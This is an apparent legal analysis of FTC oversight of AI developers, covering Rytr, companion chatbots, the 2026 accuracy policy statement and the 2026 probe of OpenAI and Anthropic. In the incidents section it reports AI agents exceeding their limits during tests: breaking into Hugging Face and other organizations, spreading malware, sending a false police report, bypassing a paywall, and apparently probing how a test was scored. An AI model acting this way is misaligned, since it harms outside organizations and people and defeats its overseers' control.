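The two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. They objected that the complaint did not identify any false review that a subscriber had published. The feature also had honest uses, such as giving a satisfied customer a first draft to correct. Ferguson argued that in earlier cases the supplier had either provided something deceptive in itself or known that the buyer would use it to deceive. He thought that condemning a tool because someone *might* commit fraud with it "threatens to turn honest innovators into lawbreakers".

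Both sides had a good case. The majority argued that Rytr's feature did more than a word processor, which only records the lies its user makes up. The feature made up the details itself, and a subscriber who produced 10,000 reviews had probably not tried that many products. But the FTC could have investigated such subscribers and shown what they did with the text. Instead, it inferred from volume alone that harm was likely, and then banned the honest uses along with the dishonest ones.

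#### The reversal

Ferguson became FTC chairman in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House told the FTC to review its existing orders and the investigations it had begun under Biden. DiResta explains in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the FTC was to make sure the investigations did not advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation, and to seek to change or set aside orders that unduly burden it.

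In December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order. It concluded that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened innovation. JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* reports that Rytr consented. It also cites Christopher Mufarrige, head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, who said that the mere possibility of misuse is not a lawful reason to condemn a technology.

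The legal reason is stronger than the policy reason. If the complaint was defective, the FTC should not have issued the order, whatever its effect on innovation. The order was also a modest burden, because it banned only one feature of one writing tool and Rytr could still sell everything else.

No court ruled on either version of the case, so neither the 2024 settlement nor the 2025 reversal established whether a toolmaker is liable. A later commission could return to the majority's theory, but a company could quote the FTC's 2025 objections in its defense.

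For now, the FTC is unlikely to act against a developer only because a criminal used its model. A general-purpose model is easier to defend than Rytr's feature because it has far more lawful uses. The developer would be at greater risk if it kept serving a customer it knew was committing fraud, or if it built a product with no real lawful use. The FTC could also challenge the developer's claims about its safeguards, even if someone else misused the model. Neither view of Rytr covers harm that a developer's own AI agents cause during testing, which is part of the FTC's current inquiry into safety incidents.

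### The inquiries into OpenAI and companion chatbots

The cases against DoNotPay and Rytr involved small companies. With the largest developers, the FTC has mostly asked questions.

#### OpenAI in 2023

In July 2023 the Washington Post published a 20-page civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The FTC wanted to know whether the company had broken consumer protection law by how it handled personal data or by putting consumers at risk of harm, including harm to their reputations.

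In the demand, the FTC asked OpenAI where it got its training data, how it trained and corrected its models, and how it assessed risks before releasing a new one. The FTC also asked for records of complaints that ChatGPT had made false or disparaging statements about people, and for information about a bug in March 2023 that had let some users see other users' conversation titles and some of their payment details.

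The payment details were the more familiar problem for the FTC, which has brought many cases against companies that failed to protect customers' data. False statements about people are harder to fit into Section 5. If ChatGPT falsely tells a user that a professor has a criminal record, the professor is harmed but may never have used the product. The FTC would have to show that this counts as an injury to consumers, or that OpenAI misled users about how reliable ChatGPT's answers were.

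No complaint or settlement appears to have followed. The inquiry began under Biden, so it fell within the review that the AI Action Plan ordered. The FTC has not said what that review concluded and may have closed the inquiry without announcing it. The inquiry showed that Section 5 was broad enough for the FTC to demand information about training and safety testing that BIS later tried to obtain through a separate reporting rule.

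#### Companion chatbots in 2025

On September 11, 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC sent 6(b) orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as friends or confidants: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Parents had recently sued Character Technologies and OpenAI over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in the companies' chatbots. In the orders, the FTC did not accuse any of the seven of breaking the law.

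The FTC asked the companies how they

- make money from the time users spend with the chatbot
- create and approve the characters that users talk to
- test for harmful effects before and after release, and limit those effects, especially on children
- tell users and parents about the product's risks and intended audience
- enforce their own rules, such as age limits
- use and share what people say in conversation.

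These questions go further than those in a typical advertising case. If the answers show that a company knew its product was harming children and left it unchanged because it held their attention, the FTC would have some of the evidence for an unfairness case, even if the company had made no promises. Children are also less able than adults to avoid such an injury themselves.

The FTC does not appear to have published its findings. That is not unusual, since it took almost four years to report on 6(b) orders it sent to social media and video companies in 2020. Chatbots may have changed a great deal by the time the FTC publishes its findings.

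#### The study of cloud partnerships

In January 2024, as part of its competition work, the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to study the links between AI developers and the companies that supply their computing power. The staff report, published a year later, covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google.

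The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares of the developers' revenue, ownership rights, and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. For example, if a cloud company invests $4 billion on the condition that the developer spends $3 billion of it on the investor's servers, most of the investment returns to the investor as sales. A rival cloud company is then less likely to win the developer as a customer, and the developer may find it expensive to switch.

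The staff also warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, and that the cloud companies were learning sensitive technical and business information about their partners. They did not allege that any partnership was illegal. The study is still relevant to oversight because the FTC can act if a few American companies unfairly keep competitors from getting the computing power whose export BIS controls.

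Ferguson has kept up the commission's interest in competition among AI companies. In September 2026 he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while supporting new regulation, according to Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026).

### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

While the FTC was withdrawing the Rytr order, Trump gave the agency a role in the dispute over state AI laws. Several states had passed such laws, and technology companies complained about having to follow many different sets of rules. Congress had considered blocking state regulation, but on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal (Tech Policy Press, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026).

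On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the order's aim as preempting (displacing with federal law) or penalizing burdensome state regulation. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone, so Trump told federal agencies to look for grounds for preemption in existing federal law.

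Trump gave the FTC a narrow instruction to explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* gives the deadline as March 11, 2026. Trump also told the commission to consult David Sacks, then his adviser on AI. *A View from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that presidents had historically avoided ordering specific policy outcomes from the FTC.

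The FTC released a proposed statement on July 1, 2026, 16 weeks late. The vote was two to zero on a commission with five seats. The official notice, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared on July 7, and the public had until July 31 to comment. Mint still described the statement as a proposal in September, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

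### What the proposed statement says

The FTC begins by arguing that AI companies have represented, openly or by implication, that their systems are meant to give users the best and most accurate output that technology and cost allow. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) reports that the FTC also cites data suggesting that more than 90 percent of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them.

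A company that secretly trains a model to pursue some other goal may therefore be deceiving its users. The FTC's example, quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), is a developer that distorts answers to factual questions to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". Mistakes caused by the limits of the technology, such as an invented court case, are not deception by themselves, but the company may still be liable if it misstates how often they happen.

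A company can avoid the problem by telling users what the model is designed to do. The FTC warns that a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough, particularly if the company's advertising still implies that the model gives the most accurate answer.

#### How a state law enters the argument

The FTC's main example is Colorado. The state's original AI law would have imposed broad duties on companies to avoid discriminatory effects, including some that arose from a customer's foreseeable use of a product. Colorado replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) calls the replacement a lighter, disclosure-focused framework. PYMNTS's *Colorado Pares Back AI Law as FTC Raises New Questions* reports that the new law entitles people who receive an adverse decision to an explanation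 of the technology's role and a chance for human review.

The FTC objects to the new law too, because a developer might still be liable for discrimination by its customers. Suppose a landlord in Denver uses a model to rank rental applicants by how likely they are to pay on time. The developer worries about a lawsuit and adjusts the rankings so that different ethnic groups get similar results, but doesn't tell the landlord. The FTC would say that the landlord paid for a prediction and received something else. It would not accept the developer's wish to comply with Colorado law as a defense.

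This is consistent with the Rytr reversal, because in both cases the commission resists holding a developer responsible for what its customers do. But the FTC also released Rytr from its order because it thought the order burdened innovation, while the new statement would expose developers to federal investigation over how they train their models. Tech Policy Press calls this a fairly aggressive theory of regulation from an administration that is trying to reduce AI rules.

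#### Objections to the theory

The landlord example assumes that the unadjusted ranking was the accurate one, but if the model learned from records that overstate missed payments in certain neighborhoods, an adjustment could improve its predictions. In its comments to the FTC, EPIC (2026) argues that the commission has not shown how complying with state law deceives anyone. The FTC's theory holds only if the adjustment makes the result less useful for the user's purpose and the developer conceals it.

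The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) also criticizes the theory, even though it agrees with the FTC that the country needs a uniform AI policy. It doubts that the companies made the promise the theory depends on. OpenAI says that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, which makes Grok, all warn of errors in their terms.

Those warnings are not a complete defense against an FTC claim, because a user who knows that a model makes mistakes does not necessarily know that its developer deliberately steers it toward a political view. The warnings do make it harder to prove that a reasonable user expected perfect objectivity. The clearest case would be against a company that promises a neutral chatbot while deliberately directing it toward liberal views, an example Mint takes from Tech Policy Press. The FTC could bring that case under ordinary false advertising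 law, as it did its case against DoNotPay.

ICLE's other main objection is based on the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about what to show in its main feeds as protected speech. ICLE argues that a developer makes similar choices when it selects training material and decides how a model should answer. It concludes that the government cannot punish a developer for its chatbot's ideology, and that the FTC should limit itself to specific false claims in marketing.

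The FTC would likely reply that it is policing misleading commercial statements, which have less protection or none, and that a company can still build a biased model if it discloses the bias. That reply is convincing when a company has made a clear promise, but weaker when the FTC has to infer the promise from general advertising and then decide whether an answer about history is "ideological". Arnold & Porter expects companies to argue that words such as "objectivity" are too vague to enforce.

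The statement could also affect safety measures, because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. According to Mondaq, it does not prohibit companies from blocking content that the First Amendment clearly does not protect, or from setting limits to prevent cyberattacks. Anthropic's classifiers against hacking in Fable 5 would fit the second exception. A refusal to explain how to grow a dangerous virus fits either exception less clearly, since scientific information is often protected speech. But a refusal is hard to call deceptive, because the user can see that the model has not answered. A developer would take a greater risk by training the model to give a deliberately poor answer and present it as its best.

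### Whether the statement can displace state law

The Federal Trade Commission says that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". This fairly summarizes the general rule but does not establish whether there is a conflict. Federal law can displace state law in four ways.

| Type of preemption | What it requires | How it applies here |
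|---|---|---|
| Express | Congress states in a law that it overrides state law | The FTC Act contains no such provision |
| Field | Congress regulates a subject so fully that it leaves the states no room | Courts have not read the FTC Act this way |
| Impossibility | A company cannot obey both laws | ICLE knows of no state AI law that creates this problem |
| Obstacle | The state law frustrates the purpose of the federal law | The FTC's best argument, but it needs evidence of hidden distortion |

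The impossibility argument fails in most cases because the FTC's own solution, disclosure, lets a company obey both laws. The developer in the Denver example could adjust its rankings to satisfy Colorado and prominently tell the landlord that it had done so. The laws would conflict only if a state required a company both to alter its model and to keep quiet about it, or to tell customers something untrue.

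The obstacle argument does not require a strict contradiction between state and federal law. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC could argue that laws like Colorado's push developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. A model may reflect thousands of small training decisions, and a landlord would not read a list of them, but a developer could explain the purpose of its adjustments in a sentence or two. ICLE finds the obstacle argument even weaker than the impossibility argument, because state AI laws do not necessarily frustrate the purposes of the FTC Act.

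Even with a good legal argument, a policy statement would have limited force. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP, describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. Such a statement tells companies how the FTC reads the law and when it may bring a case, but it creates no new duties for them and does not cancel state laws. A judge who heard a challenge to the Colorado law would decide independently what Section 5 means, and ICLE expects the statement to receive little deference. According to PYMNTS, the law firm McDermott advises companies that the proposal would not preempt Colorado law or change what they must do to comply.

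A binding FTC rule would have a better chance of overriding state laws. In 1985 a federal appeals court upheld the commission's rule on consumer credit and accepted that such a rule can override state laws that conflict with it, though it cannot displace all state law on the subject. But the FTC would first have to complete its slow rulemaking procedure. Congress could settle the question with a statute.

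The statement may influence companies and states even before a court considers it. A developer facing a discrimination claim in Colorado could cite it as the federal government's view. Another might decide not to adjust its model because it fears an FTC investigation more than a state lawsuit. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* says the theory could substantially affect emerging state laws. The immediate result for companies is less certainty, although Trump's order was meant to give them more.

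The FTC's theory applies much less to state laws on frontier model safety. Alston & Bird, another law firm, notes that states kept passing AI laws around the time of the December order, such as New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. A law that makes a developer publish a safety plan or report an accident does not require the developer to change a truthful answer, so it falls outside the question Trump asked the FTC. In late September 2026, 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to require safety testing and incident reports for AI and to leave state laws in place, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

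## The FTC's 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 the FTC began investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had broken consumer protection law. The inquiry covers incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organizations' computers during tests run by the agents' developers. The FTC has demanded documents and testimony but has not accused anyone of breaking the law. To bring a case, it would have to show deception or unfairness toward consumers, but most of the known victims are organizations.

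### What is known about the investigation

The FTC confirmed the investigation on September 30, 2026, after the New York Post reported it. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says it began in the summer, while the Post, as quoted by the Associated Press (2026), said it had been going on for months. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If so, that attack cannot have been the original reason for the investigation.

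Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that a senior FTC official told Reuters the inquiry covers the whole industry, including METR, a nonprofit research group that both companies used to analyze incidents. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) also names METR. As a nonprofit, METR is largely outside Section 5, so it is more likely to be a witness than a defendant.

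On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed the next day that these concerned potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Most of the details come from one unnamed person quoted by Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. According to that person,

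- each demand is more than 50 pages long
- the FTC wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies
- it will send demands to third-party AI organizations later
- it plans to make top executives testify about their products.

Anthropic has since confirmed part of this account. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company disclosed in its IPO filing a demand for material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security.

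An FTC spokesperson confirmed another part of the investigation on October 26, saying the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and individuals at other AI companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The spokesperson did not name the executives or the other companies, so it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI has to testify.

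Anthropic published its IPO filing the same day, warning investors that its views on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Curi writes that the administration's focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the warning. The evidence for that is thin, because OpenAI received a demand for documents on the same day as Anthropic, and people at other companies also have to testify.

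As of November 4, the FTC had announced no formal action and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae, and no complaint appears to have followed. At an early December hearing on his nomination to the commission, Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection work, told senators that he could not discuss non-public investigations. Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires* reports that he was answering a question about Google. The commission's two current members are both Republicans.

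The FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic instead of opening a general study of the AI incidents, which suggests that it is at least considering a case. Two weeks later, it opened a study of this kind into personalized pricing, voting 2–0 to send 6(b) orders to nine large companies, according to National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* (2026).

### The incidents

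From July 11 to 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the attack was still the most serious unexpected behavior the company had seen.

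On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests dating back to April. One model published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Anthropic gave further details in its share filing, which Almazora summarizes. An error left a test environment connected to the internet, which allowed four models to reach real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. In one case, a model took control of a third party's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. Almazora calls these failures previously undisclosed, but they may overlap with the breaches announced in July.

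Companies and news organizations have also reported several less damaging incidents:

- OpenAI's models used websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in ways the company had not expected. OpenAI says they saw only public information and did not compromise the sites, according to Keith.
- An Anthropic model sent a false report of a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July, which the company revealed in October. Its agents also tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website. Infobae relays both accounts from American newspapers.
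- Claude got around a paywall and collected total voter counts for Georgia without human authorization. The counts were publicly available, Almazora notes.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do. According to Infobae, he said that logs showed the systems had followed instructions and had not acted on their own. The voluntary practices that CAISI, the NSA and CISA published in October instead describe such incidents as actions that the operator did not direct.

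Ferguson's version would make it easier to blame the developers, but the FTC does not need it because an unfairness case does not require intent. A company that carelessly let its agents onto the internet could be liable even if nobody told them to attack. The remark could also let the companies accuse Ferguson of prejudging the case, because he would help decide any administrative case. In *Cinderella Career & Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), a federal appeals court set aside a commission decision after the chairman had made a speech that seemed to prejudge it. The objection would be weaker here because Ferguson spoke before the FTC had filed a complaint.

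### Deception and the companies' safety documents

Frontier developers publish two main kinds of safety document: safety frameworks, which set out how the company will test and protect its models, and system cards, which report the results of tests on a particular model. To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that such a document, or advertising based on it, was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them.

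#### Whether the documents are claims to consumers

The statement does not have to be an advertisement. In a case settled in 2020, the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of falsely claiming to offer end-to-end encryption, which would have kept even Zoom from seeing the content of its customers' calls. Zoom had made the claim partly in a technical white paper and in guides for health care companies. The FTC has also brought many cases over privacy policies, which most consumers never read.

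Developers write system cards largely for researchers and other specialists, and a card can run to hundreds of pages, so a developer could argue that an ordinary subscriber never saw it. That argument fails if the company repeats the card's claim on a product page or in a sales presentation. It is also weaker for business customers, whose security staff may read the card before they buy. Anthropic's individual and business audiences overlap. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) quotes the company's share filing, which describes individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" who go on to promote Claude at work. This may be why the FTC asked for marketing materials as well as incident records.

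The wording matters more than the type of document. The table applies the deception test to four invented statements.

| Statement | What the FTC would have to prove | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously." | Almost impossible to disprove | Very weak |
| "We run all hacking tests on systems with no internet access." | That some test systems were online | Strong, if the statement affected customers' choices |
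| "Our model refused 99 percent of dangerous requests." | That the figure was wrong, or that the test did not support the impression it gave | Depends on the test |
| "We will not release a model until it has passed an outside review." | That the company broke the promise or never intended to keep it | Strong if the company released a model without the review |

A developer that honestly believed its test systems were offline would still have no defense to the second statement, because a claim can mislead customers whether or not the company knows it is false. A single lapse would be weaker evidence than a pattern, though, especially if the developer had described its usual practice rather than guaranteed the result.

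Silence can also be deceptive if it makes another statement misleading. Suppose a company advertises its record of safe testing in May, learns in June that a model has broken into a hospital's computers, and keeps running the advertisement until September. The advertisement may have been true in May, but it would mislead customers who read it in July. The timing of disclosures could therefore be important evidence. Infobae reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were slow to give notice of some incidents.

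#### Whether the claims were material

The FTC presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material, although a company can offer evidence that a claim made no difference to customers. The presumption fits a claim that a chatbot is safe for children better than it fits a claim about the developer's laboratory. Someone who pays for help with spelling may not care whether OpenAI's test computers are online, because that does not affect the product they receive.

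A business that gives an AI agent access to its email and payment systems has more reason to care how the agent behaved in testing. A reasonable buyer would want to know if the agent exceeded its instructions, because it might do so again at work. The FTC's best deception case would therefore involve a specific false statement about how reliably agents stay within their instructions, made to customers deciding whether to use them.

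Anthropic could point to the warning in its filing that dangerous abilities may be discovered only after release. But the filing is for investors, and a company cannot correct a misleading advertisement with a warning that its customers are unlikely to see.

Developers might also claim First Amendment protection by arguing that a safety framework contributes to public debate. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about Nike's public statements about factory conditions. It treated them as commercial speech because Nike was describing its own business to potential customers. That decision does not bind federal courts, but a company's statement about how it tests its own product is even more commercial than Nike's statements were. A developer's predictions about the future of AI would have much stronger protection.

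#### Voluntary promises

The FTC can use Section 5 to enforce promises that companies make voluntarily. It confirmed its investigation one day after AI executives signed the voluntary accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). If a company advertises that it follows the accord but does not, the FTC could bring a deception case.

The FTC has previously brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to participate in voluntary privacy programs. American companies that joined these programs and agreed to their standards could receive personal data from Europe, but no law required them to join.

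### Unfairness when the victim is another company

An unfairness case would depend on the developer's testing practices, regardless of what it had promised. Each of the three elements (substantial injury, whether consumers could reasonably avoid it, and whether benefits outweigh it) raises a different difficulty.

#### Who was injured

Being a company does not rule Hugging Face out as a consumer. The FTC has long protected small businesses from fraud, and in *FTC v. IFC Credit Corp.* (2008) a federal court in Illinois accepted that businesses and nonprofits can be consumers. But the organizations in that case had signed contracts to lease equipment, whereas the harm to Hugging Face did not come from buying anything from OpenAI.

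The injured consumers in an unfairness case do not have to be the company's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a finding of unfairness against a website that let people create checks without proving that they controlled the bank account. Criminals used it to take money from strangers who had never dealt with the site.

*IFC Credit* and *Neovi* support different parts of the argument, but neither involved a company attacked by software it had not bought. The FTC would have a stronger case if it could show injury to individuals, such as Hugging Face users whose accounts the agents had reached. In Anthropic's case, a model viewed one person's data. That person is clearly a consumer, but one person's exposure may not be a substantial injury unless the data was sensitive or someone misused it.

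The FTC could also argue that the tests were *likely* to injure many people, even if they mostly did not. An agent that can break into one company could break into a bank. But courts may want evidence of more than a possibility. In 2016, a federal appeals court temporarily blocked an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, and doubted that "likely" could cover an injury with a low probability.

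#### Whether the victims could avoid it

This is the easiest part of the test for the FTC to meet. Hugging Face did not choose to take part in OpenAI's evaluation and had no warning of it. OpenAI might reply that better security would have stopped the agents. Most companies could improve their security, though, and it would be unreasonable to expect all of them to withstand hundreds of agents working together.

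#### How to weigh the benefits

The outcome may depend on how the FTC defines the practice. If the practice is "developing frontier AI", the benefits include everything the models do for medicine, programming and education. If it is "testing hacking agents without checking that they are offline", the main benefit is the time and money saved by skipping the check.

The FTC has usually chosen the narrow definition in its data security cases. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court explained the comparison in those terms, saying that the test considers the probability and expected size of the harm at a given level of security, and what consumers would pay for stronger security.

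Suppose a thorough check of a test environment costs $300,000 in staff time and delay, and prevents any escape. Without it, an agent has a 10 percent chance of escaping and doing $5 million of damage to outsiders. The expected harm is 0.10 × $5 million, or $500,000, so skipping the check is hard to justify. If the chance of escape is 5 percent, the expected harm falls to $250,000, and the developer has the better argument for skipping it. The real figures would be hard to establish, because few such incidents have occurred and the worst possible outcome is far more costly than any so far.

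Developers could also argue that realistic tests benefit the public by revealing dangerous abilities before release. This is a strong argument for running the tests, but not for running them on a system with an unintended internet connection.

### The data security precedents

The FTC has brought dozens of cases against companies with poor computer security. In *Wyndham*, it sued a hotel company after hackers broke into the company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and obtained the payment details of more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham argued that the ban on unfair practices did not cover cybersecurity and that the FTC had never told it what security the law required. The appeals court rejected both arguments. It held that a company needs only fair notice that its conduct could violate the statute, and noted that Wyndham had been hacked more than once.

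That reasoning could apply to AI developers. In early July 2026, a company might have argued that nobody could foresee an attack like the one on Hugging Face. After that attack and Anthropic's disclosures, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could easily make that argument about a later incident.

In 2025, the FTC also settled with GoDaddy, which hosts websites for many small businesses. The FTC alleged that the company's weak security let intruders into its customers' websites and put visitors to those sites at risk. As in the AI incidents, the immediate victims included businesses, although these were GoDaddy's own customers.

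The analogy to Wyndham fails in three ways, one of which helps the FTC. Wyndham failed to keep criminals out of its network, while an AI developer fails to keep its own system out of other people's networks. Because no outside criminal comes between the developer's conduct and the damage, it is easier to show that the developer caused the harm.

The difference in standards helps the developers. By the time of *Wyndham*, the FTC had published guidance and settled many similar cases, so companies could learn which practices it considered inadequate. The FTC has no such record on the containment of AI agents. The October practices can help define reasonable care from now on, but judging an April test by advice published six months later would be unfair.

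The injuries also differ. Wyndham's guests had given the hotel their card numbers, and the FTC alleged more than $10 million in fraudulent charges. Hugging Face and the victims of Anthropic's agents had not entrusted data to the developer whose agents attacked them, and no comparable loss to individuals is publicly known. On the evidence so far, an unfairness case over the July incidents would be plausible but would go beyond the FTC's precedents.

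### What an order could require

If the FTC found a violation, it would probably try to negotiate a consent order. Its orders against Zoom and GoDaddy banned misleading claims about security and required a security program that independent assessors review every two years. Such orders usually last 20 years. An order against an AI developer could adapt these terms by requiring it to

- isolate hacking tests from the internet and have a second team confirm this before each test
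- hire outside auditors to review its test facilities
- report serious incidents to the FTC within a fixed number of days
- keep evidence for any public claim about the safety of its models.

The terms of any order would have to be specific. In its final ruling on LabMD in 2018, the appeals court threw out an FTC order to maintain "reasonable" security because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to "test AI safely" would have the same defect. An order that specifies when an agent may have internet access and who must approve it would be easier to enforce.

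The FTC would also need competent auditors. It has little experience with frontier models. METR, one of the few outside groups that have examined such incidents, is part of the investigation. CAISI has suitable staff, but it has no legal duty to check compliance with FTC orders.

An FTC order can also bind executives. When the FTC settled with the alcohol delivery company Drizly over a data breach affecting about 2.5 million people, it required the chief executive to set up security programs at certain companies he might run in the future. Testimony from Anthropic's executives could establish who knew about a risk and who could have prevented it, though the demands for testimony do not show that the FTC plans a similar order against them.

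A first order would probably include no fine, so the larger threat is the penalty for violating it. Facebook paid nothing when it settled with the FTC over its privacy promises in 2012, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the resulting order. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Curi.

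#### How long it could take

A settlement could come fairly quickly. The FTC announced its settlement with Zoom in November 2020, about seven months after Zoom's encryption claims drew public attention. Contested cases take years. The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012 and settled in December 2015, and it lost the LabMD case almost five years after filing the complaint. The 2023 inquiry into OpenAI has produced no public result after more than three years.

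Developers now release major models every few months, so a contested order might describe test methods that the company stopped using long ago. Terms that require audits and incident reports would become outdated more slowly than detailed technical instructions.

### Whether companies would publish less

Liability for safety statements could discourage companies from making them. The FTC can compare a developer's precise commitments with its conduct, but it is almost impossible to prove that a promise to "act responsibly" was false. Lawyers might respond by removing dates, thresholds and test results from safety documents, which would leave researchers and customers knowing less about the models.

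The same problem affects incident reports. Much of what the public knows about the attacks comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the FTC can use those admissions against them. A competitor might conclude it is safer to investigate and say nothing.

Experience with privacy policies suggests that companies would keep publishing safety documents but word them more carefully. FTC cases did not end privacy policies, partly because California law requires many websites to have one, but the policies became long and vague. AI safety documents may change similarly, because California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026 and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks. These developers therefore cannot avoid liability by publishing nothing, but they could limit their commitments to the legal minimum.

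Staying silent about incidents is also becoming harder for AI companies to justify. According to Curi, the White House task force that Ferguson helps lead has told them to report incidents immediately.

The FTC could reduce companies' incentive to disclose less by concentrating on statements that a company knew were false or had no evidence for, and by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency. It could also say publicly that a company may report an honest test result that later proves incomplete. Without some such protection, the most open developers would face the greatest legal risk for providing information the FTC wants.

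### The suits by eight states

On October 14, the day the FTC sent its demands for documents, the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana sued OpenAI. Each state filed separately under its own consumer protection law, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*, though news reports sometimes describe the suits as one case.

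Most of the allegations concern what ChatGPT says to its users. The states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that they also allege that the harm from OpenAI's rogue agents was foreseeable, and that the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

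OpenAI replied that it has added protections for children and will keep improving them. It also said that its review of "misaligned models" had found nothing comparable to the July incident. No court has ruled on the allegations.

| | FTC investigation | State suits |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Gathering evidence; no complaint | Complaints filed in eight states |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | OpenAI |
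| Main subject | Safety incidents and possible consumer protection violations | ChatGPT's effects on users, with rogue agents as a further issue |
| Fine for a first violation | Usually unavailable | The states seek civil penalties |
| Limits on development | None proposed | Arkansas wants restrictions on advanced testing and self-improving models |

The states have a simpler case on consumer injury, because a teenager who follows ChatGPT's harmful advice is one of OpenAI's own users. Their deception claims are also easier to connect to a purchase. A parent may let a child use a chatbot because they read that it is suitable for children. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), the states want orders against misleading safety claims, and some want OpenAI to delete personal information it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors.

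The states also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety. Nuisance law could suit the agent incidents better than consumer law because the victims need not be consumers. But courts disagree about how far it extends to products, and a state would have to show that an attack on a company elsewhere interfered with the rights of its own public.

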